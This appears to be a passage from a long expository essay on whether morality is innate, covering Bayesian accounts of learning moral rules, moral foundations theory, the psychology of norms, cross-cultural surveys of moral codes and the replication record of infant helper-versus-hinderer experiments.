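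If all four are true, children have innate moral rules, or at least innate principles that generate the rules. The fourth is nearly true by definition, so the argument depends on the other three.

The trolley survey gives little support to the claim about children, because its youngest participants were about thirteen. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people judged harm caused by an action to be worse than equivalent harm caused by an omission, but this research has the same limitation if its participants were adults. Such studies show the results of moral development but not what children know before they have had much chance to learn. The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because someone who is horrified by the thought of pushing a man off a bridge will give the answer that the doctrine of double effect recommends, even without having any rule about means and side effects.

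The claim that children couldn't learn the rules matters most. Children learn many things that nobody explains to them, so even if few parents explain the doctrine of double effect to young children, as is plausible, nativists still have to show that the examples children encounter don't contain enough information. That would require a record of what children see and hear and an account of how much a good learner could infer from it. Hauser and colleagues themselves listed as an open question whether a child's environment provides enough information to construct a moral grammar.

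### How a child could learn the distinctions

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), argue that it does. Their explanation relies on the size principle, a result in Bayesian statistics, the theory of how to revise probabilities given new evidence. The principle is that if several hypotheses fit the evidence and the narrower ones are contained in the broader ones, the evidence favours the narrowest.

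May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with dice. A friend picks a die at random from a set of dice with six to ten sides and rolls it twelve times, never getting more than a five. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but the six-sided die was about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one, since (10/6)¹² ≈ 460.

Young children seem to reason about words in a similar way. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes an experiment by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum with three- and four-year-olds. When children heard a new word applied to one Dalmatian, they took it to mean dogs in general. When they heard it applied to three Dalmatians, they took it to mean only Dalmatians, presumably because three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if the word meant "dog".

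Suppose a girl is trying to work out her parents' rule about her brother's toys. It could be narrow, "don't break them", or wide, "don't break them or let them get broken". Suppose also that there are ten equally common ways to violate the wide rule. Five are acts, such as stamping on a toy car, and five are omissions, such as failing to move the car away from the dog. Only the five acts violate the narrow rule.

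If the scoldings she sees are a random sample of violations, the chance that any one of them will be for stamping on a car is 1/5 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the wide rule. The same is true of the other four acts, so each time she sees a scolding for an act, the odds in favour of the narrow rule double. After n such scoldings,

odds of narrow to wide = starting odds × 2ⁿ

If she first thought the two rules equally likely, three scoldings would make the odds 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. The table also shows the results if she starts out doubting or expecting the narrow rule.

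| Scoldings for acts | Probability of the narrow rule, starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| 3 | 47% | 89% | 99% |
| 5 | 78% | 97% | 99.7% |

The child has inferred that the rule covers only acts, though nobody has told her that acts are worse than omissions. If the rule also covered omissions, she would probably have seen a scolding for one by now. The same reasoning lets her learn wider rules where parents have them, since a single scolding for leaving a toy near the dog would show her that the rule isn't limited to acts.

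Shaun Nichols explains the difference between intended and foreseen harm in the same way. One boy makes a classmate cry to create a diversion. Another sets off the fire alarm, knowing it will make her cry. A rule against knowingly making people cry covers both boys, but a rule against doing it on purpose covers only the first. If children hear only about cases like the first boy's, they should infer the narrower rule. But May points out that many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are omissions or side effects. A full account of moral learning must also explain how people learn the wider rules that cover such wrongs, presumably from complaints about them.

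The experiments suggest that people do draw narrow conclusions from examples of acts. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the research, describes participants who read about people breaking an unfamiliar rule by causing some outcome. The participants inferred that causing it in other ways would also break the rule, but did not infer that failing to prevent it would.

*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports, however, that a single example was enough. The size principle doesn't explain this on its own, since one example raises the probability only from 50% to 67% in the toy example. People must already expect rules to be about acts, as in the last column of the table. This expectation could be innate, which would support Sripada's third model. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people learn it as an overhypothesis, a generalisation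 about what kind of rule to expect. Someone who has opened ten bags of marbles and found each to be all one colour needs to see only one marble from the next bag to guess the rest. Similarly, someone who has learned many rules, most of them about acts, will expect the next one to be about acts. Experiments with adults can't easily distinguish these explanations, because every adult has already learned many rules.

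Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, did test children, though on who a rule applies to rather than on acts and omissions. They showed 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight violations of a new rule by members of one of two unfamiliar groups. Adults and older children inferred the rule's scope roughly as the statistical evidence warranted, and younger children did so when they answered in their own words. But the children were more likely to assume that a rule applied to everyone than an unbiased Bayesian learner would be. So children can learn a rule's scope from a few examples, but they also bring prior expectations, which at five or older could be either innate or learned.

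### What the learner starts with

To consider the two rules, the girl in the toy example must already have concepts of an agent, an act, a cause and something being forbidden. She must also give each rule a starting probability and, after a scolding, revise it roughly as the formula describes. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, agrees with Nichols that people acquire morality through general learning but denies that this learning is Bayesian. If Fu is right, Nichols is wrong about how children learn, but the rules could still be learned.

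She also has to assume that the scoldings are a fair sample. Suppose her parents notice when she breaks a toy but never when she leaves one near the dog. They would scold her for the same five acts whichever rule they had, so the scoldings would be no evidence for either rule. If she realised this, she should stay at 50% however many times she was scolded; otherwise, she would become confident in the narrow rule for a bad reason.

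Most of this starting equipment isn't specifically moral. A child needs the concepts of agents, intentions and causes to predict what people will do next. The concept of something being forbidden is harder for the learning account to explain. If the girl knew only that shouting tends to follow stamping on cars, she could predict the shouting without understanding that stamping on cars is forbidden. She may therefore need an innate capacity for norms, though that is much less than innate principles about means and side effects. In a reply to a reader, Lopez accepts that children plausibly have innate social and normative capacities, but doubts that these are restricted to morality.

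Nativists can also object that a rule about broken toys is far simpler than a real moral code. Ordinary people accept excuses such as self-defence, honest mistake and provocation. They also blame carelessness, which they can recognise only by comparing someone's conduct with what a careful person would have done. Nichols shows that statistical learning could produce some moral distinctions, but nativists usually claim that learning all of this is improbable, not impossible. That is a fair objection to any claim that he has explained all of moral development, but it doesn't establish that the rest is innate, since children constantly hear people say "it was an accident" and "he hit me first".

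Nichols does have an explanation for one general feature of moral codes, the assumption that people may do anything no rule forbids. Mikhail treats this assumption as part of the innate grammar, but according to May, Nichols thinks children could infer it from how adults teach. If someone who knows the rules and wants to help you tells you what is forbidden, you can reasonably conclude that whatever they leave out is allowed.

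### Where morality and grammar differ

In *Moral nativism*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny (2010) goes further in rejecting the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. He agrees that people reliably develop the ability to think about norms, and that this ability is probably an adaptation. But he argues that adults support moral development by organising the environment children learn in. For example, they make children take turns, tell them stories in which greedy characters come to a bad end, and ask how they would like it if somebody treated them the same way. A child with this help doesn't have to infer morality from whatever she happens to overhear.

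This could explain, without any innate rules, why moral development is so reliable. If each generation of adults recreates roughly the conditions in which it learned, children will keep arriving at similar values. Such values would be highly canalised but still learned. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes the related complaint that moral psychologists write as though development drew only on nature and nurture, when culture is a third source of information.

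The comparison with grammar is weakest where adults teach morality openly. Parents tell children not to hit, lie or steal, but they don't tell them when "is" can be shortened to "'s". A foreign moral rule, even a shocking one, is also usually easy to understand once explained, while nobody can learn Italian from a short explanation.

Conscious reasoning also matters more in morality than in grammar. Hauser and colleagues admit that people who discover the principles behind their moral judgements may start to use them deliberately, whereas linguists who study the rules of grammar still talk like everybody else. Someone who discovers that she has been judging Ned and Oscar differently might decide that the difference between them doesn't matter and change her mind about Ned. Sterelny thinks that nativists who attribute moral judgement to a specialised mental module cannot plausibly explain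 what such explicit thinking does.

Adults sometimes revise their moral views a great deal. May discusses how quickly Americans became more accepting of gay people. The change occurred across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so it wasn't mainly due to younger people replacing older ones. He thinks many people had a child or friend who came out, and found that they couldn't consistently respect that person's relationship while condemning others like it. This is hard to reconcile with universal moral grammar unless its parameters can be reset in middle age. It also goes beyond Nichols's account, since these people were correcting an inconsistency rather than inferring a rule from what their elders punished.

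Lopez suggests that moral judgement would be easier to improve if people learn it. The change in attitudes somewhat supports this, though learned traits aren't always easy to change.

Even a complete moral grammar would not explain why the woman in the bribe example acts on her judgement. In the strong version of the theory, the grammar only sorts acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory, and emotions are separate from it. Prinz, by contrast, thinks that having a moral attitude requires a disposition to feel emotions such as guilt about one's own conduct. If the strong version is right, a woman whose emotions no longer worked could still judge that breaking the stranger's arm was wrong, and take the million dollars anyway.

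## Innate biases, and what moral codes share across cultures

Even if people don't inherit moral rules, they may find some rules easier to learn than others. This is the least demanding of Sripada's three models, and its best-known version is moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. Graham, Haidt and colleagues compare morality to food in *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013). People everywhere have the same five kinds of taste receptor, yet cuisines vary enormously. Haidt and Joseph looked for the moral equivalent of taste receptors, meaning concerns that recur in moral codes and that evolutionary theory could already explain. They settled on five, which they call foundations.

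| Foundation | Problem it may have evolved to solve | Something that triggers it today | Evidence cited in 2013 from other primates and infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting one's children | Baby seals | Both, for empathy and nurturing |
| Fairness | Benefiting from two-way partnerships | A vending machine that keeps your money | Both, but the primate evidence is disputed |
| Loyalty | Forming coalitions | Sports teams | Both |
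| Authority | Getting on within a hierarchy | Bosses | Primates only |
| Sanctity | Avoiding infectious disease | Unusual sexual behaviour | Neither |

Graham and colleagues use "innate" to mean "organized in advance of experience". They borrow the psychologist Gary Marcus's metaphor that genes write the first draft of the mind and experience revises it. For example, a girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders and guests so often that as an adult she will bow automatically to a politician she has never met. A girl from a secular American family may not develop this habit, even though she began with the same draft.

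### What would count against a first draft

An experiment that Susan Mineka and Michael Cook published in 1988 shows what an innate bias in learning might look like. Young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes became afraid of them after one viewing of a video in which an adult monkey reacted fearfully to a plastic snake. When the adult in the video reacted fearfully to plastic flowers, the young monkeys did not learn to fear flowers. The adult's reactions were alike, so the young monkeys were apparently readier to learn a fear of snakes than a fear of flowers.

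Graham and colleagues think children are similarly ready to learn some values. They suggest that a few vengeful role models would be enough to teach a child revenge, while twenty years of Sunday sermons might not teach her to love her enemies. But this is a guess, and most children see much more revenge than love of enemies. A fair test would have to give children equally good lessons in both, as Mineka and Cook did for snakes and flowers.

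The theory makes four claims: that the mind has a first draft, that culture edits it, that quick intuitions usually come before moral reasoning, and that morality has several foundations. Graham and colleagues accept that they would have to abandon the theory if any of these proved false. If there were no first draft, they argue, all moral ideas would be equally learnable, and a group could invent any utopian morality and pass it on to its children. They think this is clearly false, and cite Melford Spiro's 1956 study of a kibbutz among their evidence. But a utopia can fail even if its children learn its values, for example because people who do little work get as much food as everyone else. Evidence against the first draft would therefore have to come from studies of learning.

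A culture that lacked one of the foundations would be only weak evidence against the theory. Graham and colleagues expect each foundation to appear in most cultures but not all, because a culture can suppress one, as Nazi Germany did when it treated compassion as softness. That is reasonable for a bias, but it means that surveys of cultures can't test the theory very severely. They also propose five criteria for recognising a foundation: people condemn others for violating it, they react to violations quickly and with emotion, it is widespread, evidence shows that people are innately prepared for it, and it has a good evolutionary explanation. By their own account, the evidence of preparedness was incomplete for authority and missing for sanctity.

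### The objection from biology

In 2011 Christopher Suhler and the philosopher Patricia Churchland objected that the foundations lacked independent biological support. In their view, a claim that some part of the mind is innate is "hand waving" unless it at least fits the evidence from genetics, neuroscience and developmental psychology. They argued that Haidt's description of the foundations as sets of modules, or mental mechanisms specialised for particular jobs, didn't fit what neuroscientists know about how brains develop and work. They also thought the list of foundations was contrived, since industry and modesty seemed equally good candidates.

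Haidt and Joseph replied the same year with a fuller account of moral modules. In the 2013 chapter, Graham and colleagues agree that developmental psychology is a crucial test but deny that they have to point to genes or brain circuits. They argue that looking for the genes behind loyalty would be hopeless, since nobody at the time could find a set of genes that explained even 5% of the variation in people's height. By 2022, geneticists could account for about 40% of that variation among people of European ancestry, using about 12,000 genetic variants. Height is also a poor comparison because those studies explain differences between people, whereas a moral foundation is supposed to be shared by nearly everyone.

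One can show that a trait is innate without finding its genes, as Lorenz did with mallards raised among pintails. But moral foundations theory has no comparable evidence that sanctity is innate.

Graham and colleagues largely concede the point about the list. In 2007 they offered $1,000 to anyone who could establish a further foundation or show that two of the five should be merged. Nobody won the full prize, but they paid $500 each for suggesting liberty, a dislike of waste, and ownership as foundations. They also say that a reader can accept the theory without believing in modules. These concessions make the theory easier to defend but less specific. The remaining claim is that evolution has made several kinds of moral lesson easier to learn than others.

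### An innate capacity for norms

Perhaps people inherit an ability to learn norms, whatever those norms happen to be. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2012, first published 2006) define a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do, which can exist without any law or institution behind it. People are motivated to follow norms as ends in themselves, and tend to get angry with anyone who breaks them.

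Sripada and Stich begin by noting that most societies have rules about killing, assault, sharing and sex, but that these rules differ a great deal. The Semai of Malaysia forbid hitting and even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America allow people to settle disputes by violence and admire displays of fighting spirit. Even the most widespread rules usually have exceptions. In Roman Egypt, for example, brothers and sisters married openly. Sripada and Stich also warn that "murder is wrong" isn't a real moral universal, because "murder" just means killing that isn't allowed. To compare societies, one has to ask in neutral terms who may kill whom, and when.

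One proposal is that everyone has two innate mechanisms, one for acquiring norms and one for acting on them. Suppose a girl sees her cousin scolded for eating before their grandfather. The first mechanism would treat the scolding as a sign that there is a norm, work out what it is ("elders eat first") and store it. The second would make her want to wait for her grandfather even when nobody is watching, and feel annoyed when her cousin doesn't. These mechanisms may have some biases, such as a tendency to copy the majority or people with prestige, but they could learn almost any rule.

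This would explain why people can hold a norm firmly whatever it requires. If only the capacity for norms is innate, it can give people strong motives that need not be kind. The woman in the bribe example would refuse to break the stranger's arm because her community forbids it, but the same mechanisms could have made her willing if her community had demanded it. Prinz describes a real case among the Ilongot of the Philippines, where a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from the next village.

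Sripada and Stich's evidence is that norms exist in every society, matter a great deal, appear early in childhood and motivate people even when nobody will reward them. They also point out that isolated groups have norms, so norms can't have spread from one society in the recent past. All of this fits their proposal, but most of it could also be explained by learning, as the universality of cooking can. For example, someone who tips in a restaurant where she will never eat again may have an intrinsic motive to follow norms, or a habit she formed in restaurants where tipping benefited her.

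### Learning how to have norms

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) accepts that norms are crucial to human cooperation but doubts that people inherit mechanisms specifically for them. She objects to defining norms as rules because it is unclear what a rule in someone's head would be, and because the definition seems to assume that people follow norms by consulting something like sentences. She prefers to start with people's behavior, namely complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on whether others have complied.

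On Heyes's account, people do these things with two kinds of mental process. The first kind is innate but general-purpose, such as learning from reward, which humans share with many other animals. The second is specific to norms, but children build it by interacting with other people, using their abilities to reason and to think about minds. Heyes calls such a culturally inherited ability a "cognitive gadget". If she is right, adults pass on the ability to understand rules as well as the rules, so a community that stopped discussing right and wrong with its children might lose both.

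In *Is morality a gadget?*, Heyes (2019) distinguishes between learning *from* other people and learning *about* them. Children in West Africa learn from adults how to grate, wash and boil bitter cassava, which contains so much cyanide that anyone working out the method alone would probably die before succeeding. A child who discovers that people cry when she hits them has learned about other people, but nobody has passed knowledge on to her. Only learning from others lets a moral code accumulate improvements over generations, as the method for preparing cassava did. Heyes says she could not find out whether morality is a gadget, partly because researchers know so little about children's day-to-day experience.

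Heyes's account and Sripada and Stich's make different predictions about a child who sees people obey norms and punish violators but hears hardly any discussion of either. If the capacity for norms is innate, the child should still come to understand that there are rules. If Heyes is right, the child should pick up habits of obedience but struggle to say what a rule requires in a new situation. Researchers could look for this difference in deaf children whose parents don't sign, though these children miss much more than talk about norms. Heyes complains that supporters of the two views rarely test them against each other.

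### Morality as a by-product

Prinz thinks morality may not need an evolved mechanism of its own. He compares it to a flea circus in which fleas seem to play catch. The trainer coats a ball in a chemical that fleas dislike, and each flea that touches the ball pushes it away towards another. The fleas are using an aversion that evolved for something other than playing catch.

Prinz applies this to purity rules. People naturally feel disgust at rotting meat and bodily fluids. A society that wants to condemn another behaviour can point out that it resembles these things, then teach people to be ashamed of doing it and to blame others who do. Its members will then appear to have a purity foundation. But disgust doesn't always lead to condemnation. Haidt and colleagues told people about a man who had sex with a dead chicken, and found that American college students were disgusted but didn't consider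 him immoral, while poor Brazilians condemned him.

Prinz also doubts that there is a universal rule against harm. People have tolerated harm for punishment, conquest, beauty and fun, and he argues that a rule with such open-ended exceptions just means "don't harm people unless you have a reason", which is equally true of any other act. This seems too quick, because a rule about which acts need an excuse has some content even if societies accept different excuses. People everywhere may expect someone to justify hitting a stranger, but nobody expects him to justify humming. Prinz's alternative explanation of such rules is a better argument. People like company and hate to see their friends hurt, but they are also clever enough to see that violence can benefit them, so any group that wants to live in peace will need rules against it.

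Prinz extends the argument to incest. If people naturally avoid sex with close relatives, they don't need a rule against it, so many societies should have no such rule. He cites a survey in which the anthropologist Nancy Thornhill found taboos on incest within the immediate family in only 44% of societies. But Sripada and Stich report that nearly all societies have such norms. The two findings may measure different things, since a society could disapprove of incest without having an explicit rule, and an anthropologist might never hear of a rule that nobody breaks. Neither side can rely on these figures until someone reconciles them.

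Prinz is closer to moral foundations theory than he first appears. Graham and colleagues agree with him that disgust probably evolved to protect people from disease and was only later used to judge other people's sex lives. They disagree with him about whether children need a society to turn disgust into something like a moral attitude. They mention the game of "cooties", in which children treat a classmate as contagious. The game tends to begin at age seven or eight without adult encouragement, even in societies that discourage treating people as unclean. This is suggestive, but children could have learned the game from older children.

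It is also unclear how much of the emotional basis of morality is innate. Many psychologists think people inherit a tendency to catch each other's emotions. But Heyes describes an experiment in which people smiled while watching someone grimace, and grimaced while watching someone smile. After sixteen such trials, they were more likely than other people to grimace at a smile. This shows that experience can quickly reverse the response, but not that experience created it.

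### Surveys of moral codes

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the idea that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. They listed seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They then searched anthropologists' descriptions of the ethics of 60 societies, over 600,000 words in all, to see whether people thought each behaviour good or bad.

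They found 962 cases in which a society morally judged one of the seven behaviours, and in 961 the society approved. The exception was Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most societies, and they were about equally common in every region.

This is strong evidence that societies rarely condemn cooperation itself. But the study recorded only whether people approved of a behaviour, not how much of it they expected, to whom they thought they owed it, or what they did when two duties conflicted. Two societies may both approve of helping relatives and of being fair, even if a good man in one gives his brother a job and a good man in the other gives it to the best applicant. The study also doesn't show that morality is *only* about cooperation, because the researchers didn't look for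 anything else, such as rules about purity.

Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral Universals*, used a computer to extend the survey to 256 societies. They compiled a dictionary of words connected with each of the seven behaviours, and a program counted how often those words appeared in passages about morality. They again found most of the seven in most societies and in every region, with small differences between regions and between ways of getting food. They also checked the program's results against the earlier hand-coded ones. But counting words is crude, because "obey" counts whether people are praising obedience or complaining about it. The two studies also share an author, a theory and an archive, so the later one isn't a fully independent replication.

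In *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) found more variation when they asked people to judge specific acts. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or small farmers, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. People heard stories about theft, violence, poisoning and breaking a food taboo, in which someone acted either deliberately or by accident. Some stories included possible excuses, such as self-defence or insanity.

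In every society, people took intentions or circumstances into account, but how much they did so varied widely. Intentions made the most difference in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village, and very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa. This may be partly because people in many Pacific societies think it improper to speculate about what is in someone else's mind.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone has a fixed innate principle making deliberate harm much worse than accidental harm. They are compatible with a weak innate bias that culture can strengthen or nearly erase. They are also compatible with people learning the distinction, because anyone can notice that a man who poisoned a well on purpose is more likely to do it again than a man who did it by mistake. With about thirty people per society, the study can't rank the ten societies very precisely.

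### Why do moral codes overlap?

Innate biases could explain what moral codes have in common, but so could the fact that societies faced the same problems, which Prinz emphasises. Graham and colleagues admit that people might have invented turn-taking just as every society has invented ways to carry water. Moral codes may also be similar because they descend from a common source. All living people descend from populations in Africa, which may already have had rules about sharing and violence, and parents may have been teaching versions of those rules to their children ever since.

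All three explanations predict that most societies will approve of returning favours, so finding that they do is hardly evidence for one over the others. Studying more societies doesn't necessarily help, because if sixty societies inherited a rule from the same ancestors, they are in effect one observation. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Choosing culturally distant societies, as Curry and colleagues did, reduces the problem but can't remove it if the rule dates from before all the societies separated.

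Differences between societies are more informative. If moral codes are similar mainly because of common descent, societies with related languages should share arbitrary details of their rules, such as which cousins one may marry, even when they live in different conditions. If the similarities come mainly from shared problems, rules should vary with living conditions instead. Prinz, for example, says the Machiguenga of Peru make small offers in bargaining experiments because their family farms don't depend much on outsiders.

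But such variation can't rule out innate biases, because a bias might respond to conditions. Hunter-gatherers are generally egalitarian, yet hierarchies appear quickly when groups take up farming. Graham and colleagues see this as a sign that hunter-gatherers have an innate readiness for hierarchy that they normally suppress. An equally possible explanation is that farming produces stores of food, which give the people who control them power over others, who learn to defer.

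A moral version of the experiment with snakes and flowers would provide better evidence. Researchers could invent some purity rules and some rules about something else, such as colours, and teach them to young children with the same number of examples and the same punishments. They would need to do this both in societies that moralise purity a great deal and in societies that hardly do. If children in both learned the purity rules faster, that would be good evidence of an innate bias. If only the children who already lived with many purity rules learned them faster, the more likely explanation would be that they had learned what sort of rule to expect. The children would have to be very young, because even a five-year-old has heard adults say "that's dirty" hundreds of times.

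## What infants and toddlers prefer

Psychologists have looked for the beginnings of morality in infants because infants have had far less time than five-year-olds to learn what adults praise and forbid. Infants can't answer questions, but from about five months they can reach for one of two puppets, and researchers can time how long even younger infants look at something. Most of the evidence about infants' social preferences comes from these two measures.

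### The climber on the hill

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed 6- and 10-month-olds a puppet show in which a wooden disc with eyes, the climber, tried twice to get up a steep slope and slid back both times. In some scenes, a helper then pushed the climber up from below to the top, where it bounced up and down. In the others, a hinderer pushed it down from above to the bottom. The helper and hinderer were wooden blocks with eyes, and the researchers swapped their roles between infants, so a liking for one shape couldn't explain the results.

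The scenes alternated until the infants lost interest, normally when their looking time over three scenes in a row had fallen to half its initial level. An experimenter then held out both characters. Fourteen of the sixteen 10-month-olds reached for the helper, and so did all twelve of the 6-month-olds. If infants chose at random, all twelve would pick the helper in only about one in 4,000 runs of the experiment.

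To test whether the infants just liked seeing things go up, Hamlin and colleagues removed the climber's eyes and never let it move by itself, so that the other characters were only pushing a block around. Neither age group then showed a preference, with four of twelve 6-month-olds choosing the character that pushed the block up. In another experiment, infants chose between the helper or the hinderer and a neutral character that moved along the hill without touching the climber. In each age group, seven of eight infants preferred the helper to the neutral character, and seven of eight preferred the neutral character to the hinderer. Infants therefore seemed both to like helpers and to dislike hinderers.

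The researchers also showed the infants the climber approaching either the helper or the hinderer. The 10-month-olds looked longer when it approached the hinderer (5.0 seconds) than the helper (3.8 seconds), as if this surprised them. The 6-month-olds showed no significant difference, so they apparently preferred the helper without expecting the climber to prefer it too.

Hamlin and colleagues gave two reasons for connecting these results with innate morality. First, the infants judged the characters as unaffected third parties, which is one component of a real moral judgement. Second, being able to tell cooperators from freeloaders would have been useful to any animal that hunts or shares food in groups, as the theories of reciprocity and partner choice imply. They concluded that their findings supported the view that this ability is universal and unlearned, but accepted that much of a full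 moral system is beyond infants.

Later work made stronger claims. *3-month-olds show a negativity bias in their social evaluations* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2010) reported that even 3-month-olds looked much longer at a neutral character than at a hinderer (12.3 seconds against 2.9), but about equally long at a neutral character and a helper. In *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2013), Hamlin argued for an innate "moral core" that stays essentially intact throughout life and constrains how experience shapes a person's morality.

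### Helping or bouncing?

In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), Scarf, Imuta and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation after watching the original videos. The climber bounced after the helper pushed it up, but not after the hinderer pushed it down. Infants might enjoy the bouncing, dislike the collisions, and reach for whichever character they associate with more fun.

Researchers varied where the climber bounced in a test of forty-eight 10-month-olds. When it bounced only at the top, 12 of 16 infants chose the helper, but when it bounced only at the bottom, 12 of 16 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, the infants split evenly. Another eight infants saw a helper push the climber up, but the climber did not bounce, and seven of them preferred a neutral character to the helper. If infants were evaluating help, they should have preferred the helper in every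 condition.

Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that Scarf's climber didn't look as though it wanted to reach the top, and that pushing it uphill would help only if it did. Its pupils were loose, so it often looked downhill when it was on the slope, while the original climber's pupils were fixed in the direction of the summit.

She showed infants aged 6 to 11 months videos from her laboratory and Scarf's. The climber bounced at the top in both, yet 20 of 24 infants chose the helper after watching her videos and only 9 of 24 did after watching Scarf's. She then made new puppet shows to test the effects of gaze and bouncing separately. When the climber looked uphill and never bounced, 19 of 25 infants chose the helper. When it bounced but its eyes were loose, 12 of 25 did.

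This is a good answer to the claim that bouncing alone explains the preference. But neither theory explains the results from both laboratories. If infants fall back on bouncing when they can't tell what the climber wants, Hamlin's infants should have preferred the helper in Scarf's videos, as Scarf's own infants did, but they didn't. With about twenty infants in each group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

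Woo and Spelke (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents who help others*, mention that infants may instead interpret the bouncing as happiness and like the helper because someone was happy near it. The preference would then be social, but it would not be an evaluation of helping. Hamlin's result without bouncing also counts against this explanation, if other laboratories can reproduce it.

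### Attempts to repeat the results

*Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts in Hungary to repeat a related study by Hamlin and Wynn. A puppet struggles to open a transparent box with a rattle inside, and another puppet either helps it lift the lid or slams the lid shut. In the original study, 12 of 16 infants chose the helper. Two teams repeated the experiment with 9-month-olds, the second with detailed advice from Hamlin, and neither found a significant preference. Each had a 77% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, and together they had a 96% chance. But the original study's 16 infants were too few to estimate the effect accurately, so the real effect may just be smaller than the one it found.

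Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* They used animations made by Hamlin and her colleague Brandon Woo, and sent Hamlin recordings of their pilot sessions so that she could correct the procedure. Half of their infants chose the helper, whereas 23 of 32 had done so when Woo and Hamlin used the same animations. The infants in the 2020 study were older than those in the 2007 study, and watched only six scenes instead of continuing until they lost interest. But those who had lost more interest were no more likely to choose the helper, so too little viewing is not a very convincing explanation for the result.

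Schlingloff and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian, who combined 26 published and unpublished studies and found an overall preference for helpful characters. Margoni and Surian warned that negative results may have gone unreported, and found that Hamlin and her collaborators tended to get larger effects than independent laboratories. The other laboratories may have missed an important detail of the procedure, or the early results may have been partly luck.

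*Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (Lucca et al., 2024), which Hamlin co-authored, reported a large study whose researchers had agreed on the analysis in advance. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and obtained usable data from 567, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. In the hill scenario, 49.34% chose the helper. With an inanimate object in place of the climber, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

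If about half of the 567 infants saw the climber, the margin of error on that 49% is around six percentage points. The study could have missed a real preference of 55%, but not one of 80% or 90%. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the effect is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

Since then, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) have reported a clear positive result in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*. Infants watched videos at home in which a toy bear dropped its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back and another always ran off with it. The rabbits then appeared side by side for thirty seconds, and the infants looked at the helpful one for an average of 10.1 seconds and at the other for 6.6.

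| Study | Age in months | Scenario and measure | Infants who preferred the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin and colleagues, 2007 | 6 and 10 | Hill, reaching | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Hamlin, original videos | 6 to 11 | Hill, reaching | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Salvadori and colleagues, first team | 9 | Box, reaching | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Salvadori and colleagues, second team | 9 | Box, reaching | 12 of 24 (50%) |
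| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14 to 16 | Hill, reaching | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Lucca and colleagues | 5.5 to 10.5 | Hill, reaching | 49% |
| Woo and colleagues | 11 | Ball, looking | 22 of 24 (92%) |

Woo and colleagues suggest several reasons why they succeeded where others failed. Earlier studies had found larger effects with the ball scenario than with the hill or the box. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach, and it doesn't require an infant to deal with a stranger. The multi-laboratory study took place soon after the COVID-19 lockdowns, when infants may have been unusually wary of new people. These explanations are reasonable, and another research group has also found a preference for helpers with the ball scenario, in children over a year old. But Woo and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results, and nobody has yet tested the ball scenario on nearly as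 large a scale as the hill.

The same paper also shows how fragile the preference is. In a second experiment, one rabbit always behaved the same way, while the other did the opposite four times and then copied it once. In the planned analysis, infants looked somewhat longer at the more helpful rabbit. However, that analysis ignored the fact that an infant looking at one rabbit can't be looking at the other. When Woo and colleagues used the share of looking time instead, the difference was no longer significant, and only 27 of 48 infants looked more at the helpful rabbit. In a third experiment, the one matching act came first, and infants showed no preference (35 of 69). Woo and colleagues conclude that infants' ability to evaluate inconsistent characters is "seriously limited, if present at all".

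Nobody in an infant's life is perfectly consistent. An older brother may return her ball four times and run off with it the fifth. If one lapse in five is enough to confuse her, her ability to tell helpful people from unhelpful ones can't be much use yet for choosing whom to trust.

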